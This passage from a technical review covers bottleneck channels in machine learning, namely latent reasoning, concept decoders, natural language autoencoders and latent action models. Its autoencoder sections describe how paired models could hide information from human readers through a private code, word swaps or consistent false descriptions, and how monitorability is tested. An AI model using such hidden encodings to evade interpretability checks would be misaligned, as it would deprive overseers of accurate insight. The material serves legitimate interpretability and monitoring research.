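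CALR's main remaining weakness is in generating the latents that pass through the channel. The frozen reader answered 96.7% of problems correctly from the reference latents, 62.5% from the latents CALR generated and 0.5% from a blank page. The 96.7% mostly measures how well the reader can use latents, because the reference latents come from a complete solution. But it also shows that 32 latents can hold what the reader needs, so the drop to 62.5% means CALR often fails to generate such latents from the question.

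### Hiding the question or the source

A system can also separate the part that writes to the channel from the part that reads it. Two tools for describing a target model's activations do this in different ways.

#### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder receives the target model's activations but not the question. For each token, it scores 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 highest-scoring ones. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a few added weights, receives these concepts and the question but never the activations.

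If the encoder could see the question, it could work out the answer and use a few concepts as a code for it. Since it can't, it has to pass on information that will be useful for many questions. Hiding the activations from the decoder prevents it from bypassing the concepts.

The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The target model read 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder described that model's activations on the last 16, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and taught the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumed about a user.

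Part of the channel can fall out of use during such training. In one run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any token's top 16. Adding a loss term that pushes nearly active unused concepts toward the current activation kept more than 90% of the concepts in use.

The question training did not include questions about users' age and gender, but the system eventually matched a decoder on them that could read the activations directly. The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, but Huang and colleagues found that it reduced performance on some more complex tasks.

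The concepts are a bottleneck only for information from the activations. The decoder can still guess from the question and its own knowledge, so a baseline without concepts is still needed. The concepts also keep their numerical strengths, which could carry hidden information just as small differences between concept scores can. Their labels don't always make the answer obvious, either. In one example where the user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

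#### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* uses ordinary text as the bottleneck. In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

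loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for better reconstructions.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so both models first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts. The reconstructions then explain about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, which rises to 60% to 80% after full training.

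The reconstructor has no direct access to the activation, so the description must contain information about it. But the loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, for example by using paragraph order to encode information.

The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

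They also found that the description's meaning can affect the target model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model switched to a line about a mouse or a house.

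### When a necessary channel carries the wrong content

Closing the direct route forces information through the channel, but it doesn't determine what that information is.

#### Latent actions that copy the next frame

A *latent action model* learns about actions from videos without action labels. One part takes the current frame, x, and the next frame, y, and produces a latent action, z. Another part takes x and z and predicts y. Ideally, z encodes something like "the arm moves left", which a robot could reuse in other scenes.

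The predictor can learn what is new in y only through z. But if z contains a copy of y or of its background, the predictor can reproduce the next frame without learning what actions do. This is leakage rather than bypass, because the predictor still depends on the channel. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) also describes the opposite failure, in which z becomes uninformative and the predictor uses only the current frame.

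Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, published a proof in May 2026 that some leakage is unavoidable in a simplified model, where both parts are linear and

y = x + effect of the action + change in the background.

The argument has three steps.

1. The predictor can't know an unpredictable background change from x, so it can learn of the change only from z.
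2. If z doesn't depend on the new background, the prediction contains an error as large as the variation in the background that z could have reported.
3. Letting z report that variation removes the error without changing the predictor, so a z that ignores the new background can't minimize the loss.

The proof assumes that the background varies in every direction in which the frames can differ. It shows that the best z contains some information about the future background, but not that z copies the whole frame.

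Background changes can even keep the action out of z. Suppose an arm moves by +1 or −1 while a lamp's brightness changes by +3 or −3, both at random. Leaving out the arm's movement adds 1 to the squared error, and leaving out the lamp's change adds 9. If z is a single number computed linearly from the frames, the error is lowest when z encodes the lamp's change.

The researchers tested for leakage in LAPA, a nonlinear latent action model, with pairs of videos that showed two different robots making the same movement. They computed z from a current frame with the first robot and a next frame with the second, then had the predictor continue from the first robot's frame. If z had contained only the movement, the prediction would have shown the first robot, but it looked like the second.

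Similarity between frames is in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. Compared with normal predictions for each robot, similarity to the first robot's next frame fell by 7.3 decibels (more than five times the squared error), while similarity to the second robot's fell by only 1.9 (about one and a half times).

#### Why another study found little copying

In January 2026, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues reported in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* that their models could not copy the next frame. They trained the models on a large collection of YouTube videos and limited the information in each model's z by keeping most of its values near zero, adding noise, or allowing only a fixed set of codes.

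The test for copying used videos made by joining the start of one video to the end of another. A model that stored the whole next frame in z would predict the first frame after the cut as accurately as any other frame. Instead, the prediction error at least doubled in every model.

This test can rule out perfect copying, but not partial leakage. As the researchers gave z more capacity, more of the new scene appeared after a cut, though in very poor quality. In the robot test, z has to carry much less information, because only the robot's appearance changes and the scene stays similar. So a model that fails to copy an entire new scene could still leak a robot's appearance.

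The two studies' models also predicted different things. Garrido and colleagues' model predicted features from a frozen video encoder, while LAPA's predicted images. Lee and colleagues show that leakage should shrink when the features are less sensitive to the background, which could explain part of the difference in results.

Both tests use pairs of frames that ordinary video would not contain. When the robot or the whole scene suddenly changes, the model can predict the next frame only if z encodes that change. Garrido and colleagues note that a model that copies in this situation might not do so normally. The tests are therefore better evidence of what z can carry than of how much it usually leaks.

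#### Transferring actions between videos

A latent action z computed from one video should also work in another. Garrido and colleagues tested this by computing z from video A and applying it to an unrelated video B. They then computed z again from the resulting prediction and applied it back to A. In one example, the z computed from a man moving left made a flying ball move left, and the z computed from the ball made the man move left again.

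The table gives results on Kinetics, a set of videos of human activities. The error measures how different two images look, and the last two columns show how many times larger it became.

| Limit on z | Normal error | After a cut | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly zeros, high capacity | 0.20 | ×2.4 | ×1.30 |
| Noise, high capacity | 0.21 | ×2.5 | ×1.34 |
| Noise, low capacity | 0.33 | ×2.1 | ×1.13 |
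| Fixed codes, low capacity | 0.34 | ×2.0 | ×1.03 |

A good transfer score can be misleading. If z copied frames from A, it would reproduce them in B, and the second z would recover them perfectly. An empty z would also transfer perfectly, because applying it would change nothing. The fixed codes transferred best but had the highest normal error, so they may have carried little information. All three columns are needed because the cut test helps rule out copying and the normal error helps rule out an empty channel.

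#### Reducing the leakage

Transfer can also be part of training. Lee and colleagues computed z from one version of a scene and used it to predict the next frame of another version. Background information from the first version doesn't help with the second, but information about the shared movement does. They compared this with two other remedies on real robot videos. One trained z to predict recorded actions, and the other replaced raw images with features from a pretrained vision model.

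They repeated the robot-swap test and measured how well a linear probe could predict the arm's movement from z. In the table, a higher decibel value means a closer match.

| Training | Match to the correct robot | Match to the swapped robot | Movement the probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.5 dB | 21.2 dB | 42% |
| With paired scenes | 22.3 dB | 19.1 dB | 36% |
| With recorded actions | 22.8 dB | 18.8 dB | 12% |
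| With pretrained features | 22.6 dB | 19.2 dB | 32% |

After standard training, the predictions looked more like the swapped robot than the correct one. All three remedies reversed this. Training z to predict recorded actions had the largest effect on the probe, as one would expect. That remedy requires data that latent action models are meant to do without, while paired scenes require two versions of the same movement.

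CLAW adds a second prediction of the next frame from z alone and trains z to make that prediction fail. A frame copied into z would help this prediction, but "move left" helps little without the current frame to show what is moving. The penalty starts near zero and grows, so that the main predictor learns to rely on z before the penalty is large.

Ayalew and colleagues tested CLAW by having agents imitate videos. In a survival game, the CLAW agents collected wood in 86.0% of runs, compared with 80.5% for the best earlier method. In a robot simulation, CLAW did slightly worse than an earlier method at pushing a button (15.0% against 16.5%). These scores measure how useful the actions are but don't show how much of the next frame the actions leak.

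#### Descriptions that are false but useful

Natural language autoencoders face a similar problem, because a description can help the reconstructor without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contained false claims about the text the target model had read, and that these claims did not become less common during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

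*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that began training from implausible descriptions instead of sensible summaries. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. A false description can be useful for reconstruction if its errors are consistent and the reconstructor can learn to interpret them, or if a few accurate words are enough.

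Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will learn the truth from the descriptions. If the verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "tax" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing, the reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but a person will read "tax" where the description should say "dog".

A direct test is whether a reader can use a description to tell a true account from a false one. For about 95 conversations with each of two target models, Denamganaï had a model write a true account and then change one or two claims to create false versions. The score is 0% for a reader given a description of the wrong conversation and 100% for a perfect ranking.

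Readers scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to with descriptions from Qwen2.5-7B. But an AI judge using those descriptions scored only 12% at picking the true account from close alternatives. The judge scored about 25% with descriptions from Gemma-3-12B, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation directly.

For Qwen, a reconstructor from another autoencoder did no worse, even though it had never trained with this verbalizer, so a private code doesn't explain the low score. The descriptions seem to preserve the topic but lose or distort the details. The tests used the released autoencoders for two fairly small models, so the scores may not carry over to larger ones.

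### Retesting the repaired model

After a repair, a team should rerun its original ablations on the same examples to compare results before and after. It should also add tests that the model was not trained to pass, because a model trained with the question hidden will probably do well on a test that hides the question. Similarly, decoding CALR's latents recovered 74% of the arithmetic steps, but the decoder was the same text-recognition model that had supervised their training. The result shows that the training worked, but a different decoder would be a more independent check.

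Next, the team should decide what the model ought to do when the channel and the other inputs disagree, then test those cases. A robot should follow a feasible instruction even if the scene usually appears with another task. The team should also test whether the robot reaches for an object's new position after someone moves it, because some repairs make the model rely more on the instruction and less on the camera.

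Complete reliance on a derived channel isn't always desirable. CALR fails when given another problem's latents, even when it can see the question, so it is unlikely to correct mistakes in its own latents. To catch such mistakes, a system could have a separate part solve the problem from the question and flag any disagreement, without letting that part influence the answer.

The team should also record how much the repair reduces accuracy. The fairest comparison is with a model that has the same training but an open direct route, as in the Markovian experiments. Comparing the result with the best available alternative shows what users give up. CALR scored 17.4 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K-Aug. On GSM-Hard, which has the same kinds of problems with larger numbers, it scored 36.6 points lower (16.8% against 53.4%). Reporting only the first result would greatly understate the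 loss on harder arithmetic.

Further training can undo a repair, especially if the model can see the other inputs in normal use. Every 500 steps during refinement, CALR's training replaces earlier blocks of latents with zeros or another problem's latents and measures how much accuracy falls on 200 problems. The answering part begins to influence how the latents form once both replacements have lowered accuracy by at least 3 points in two checks in a row, or at step 8,000 at the latest. A team could run the same kind of check after every later round of training, and stop or change the training if the drop in accuracy begins to shrink.
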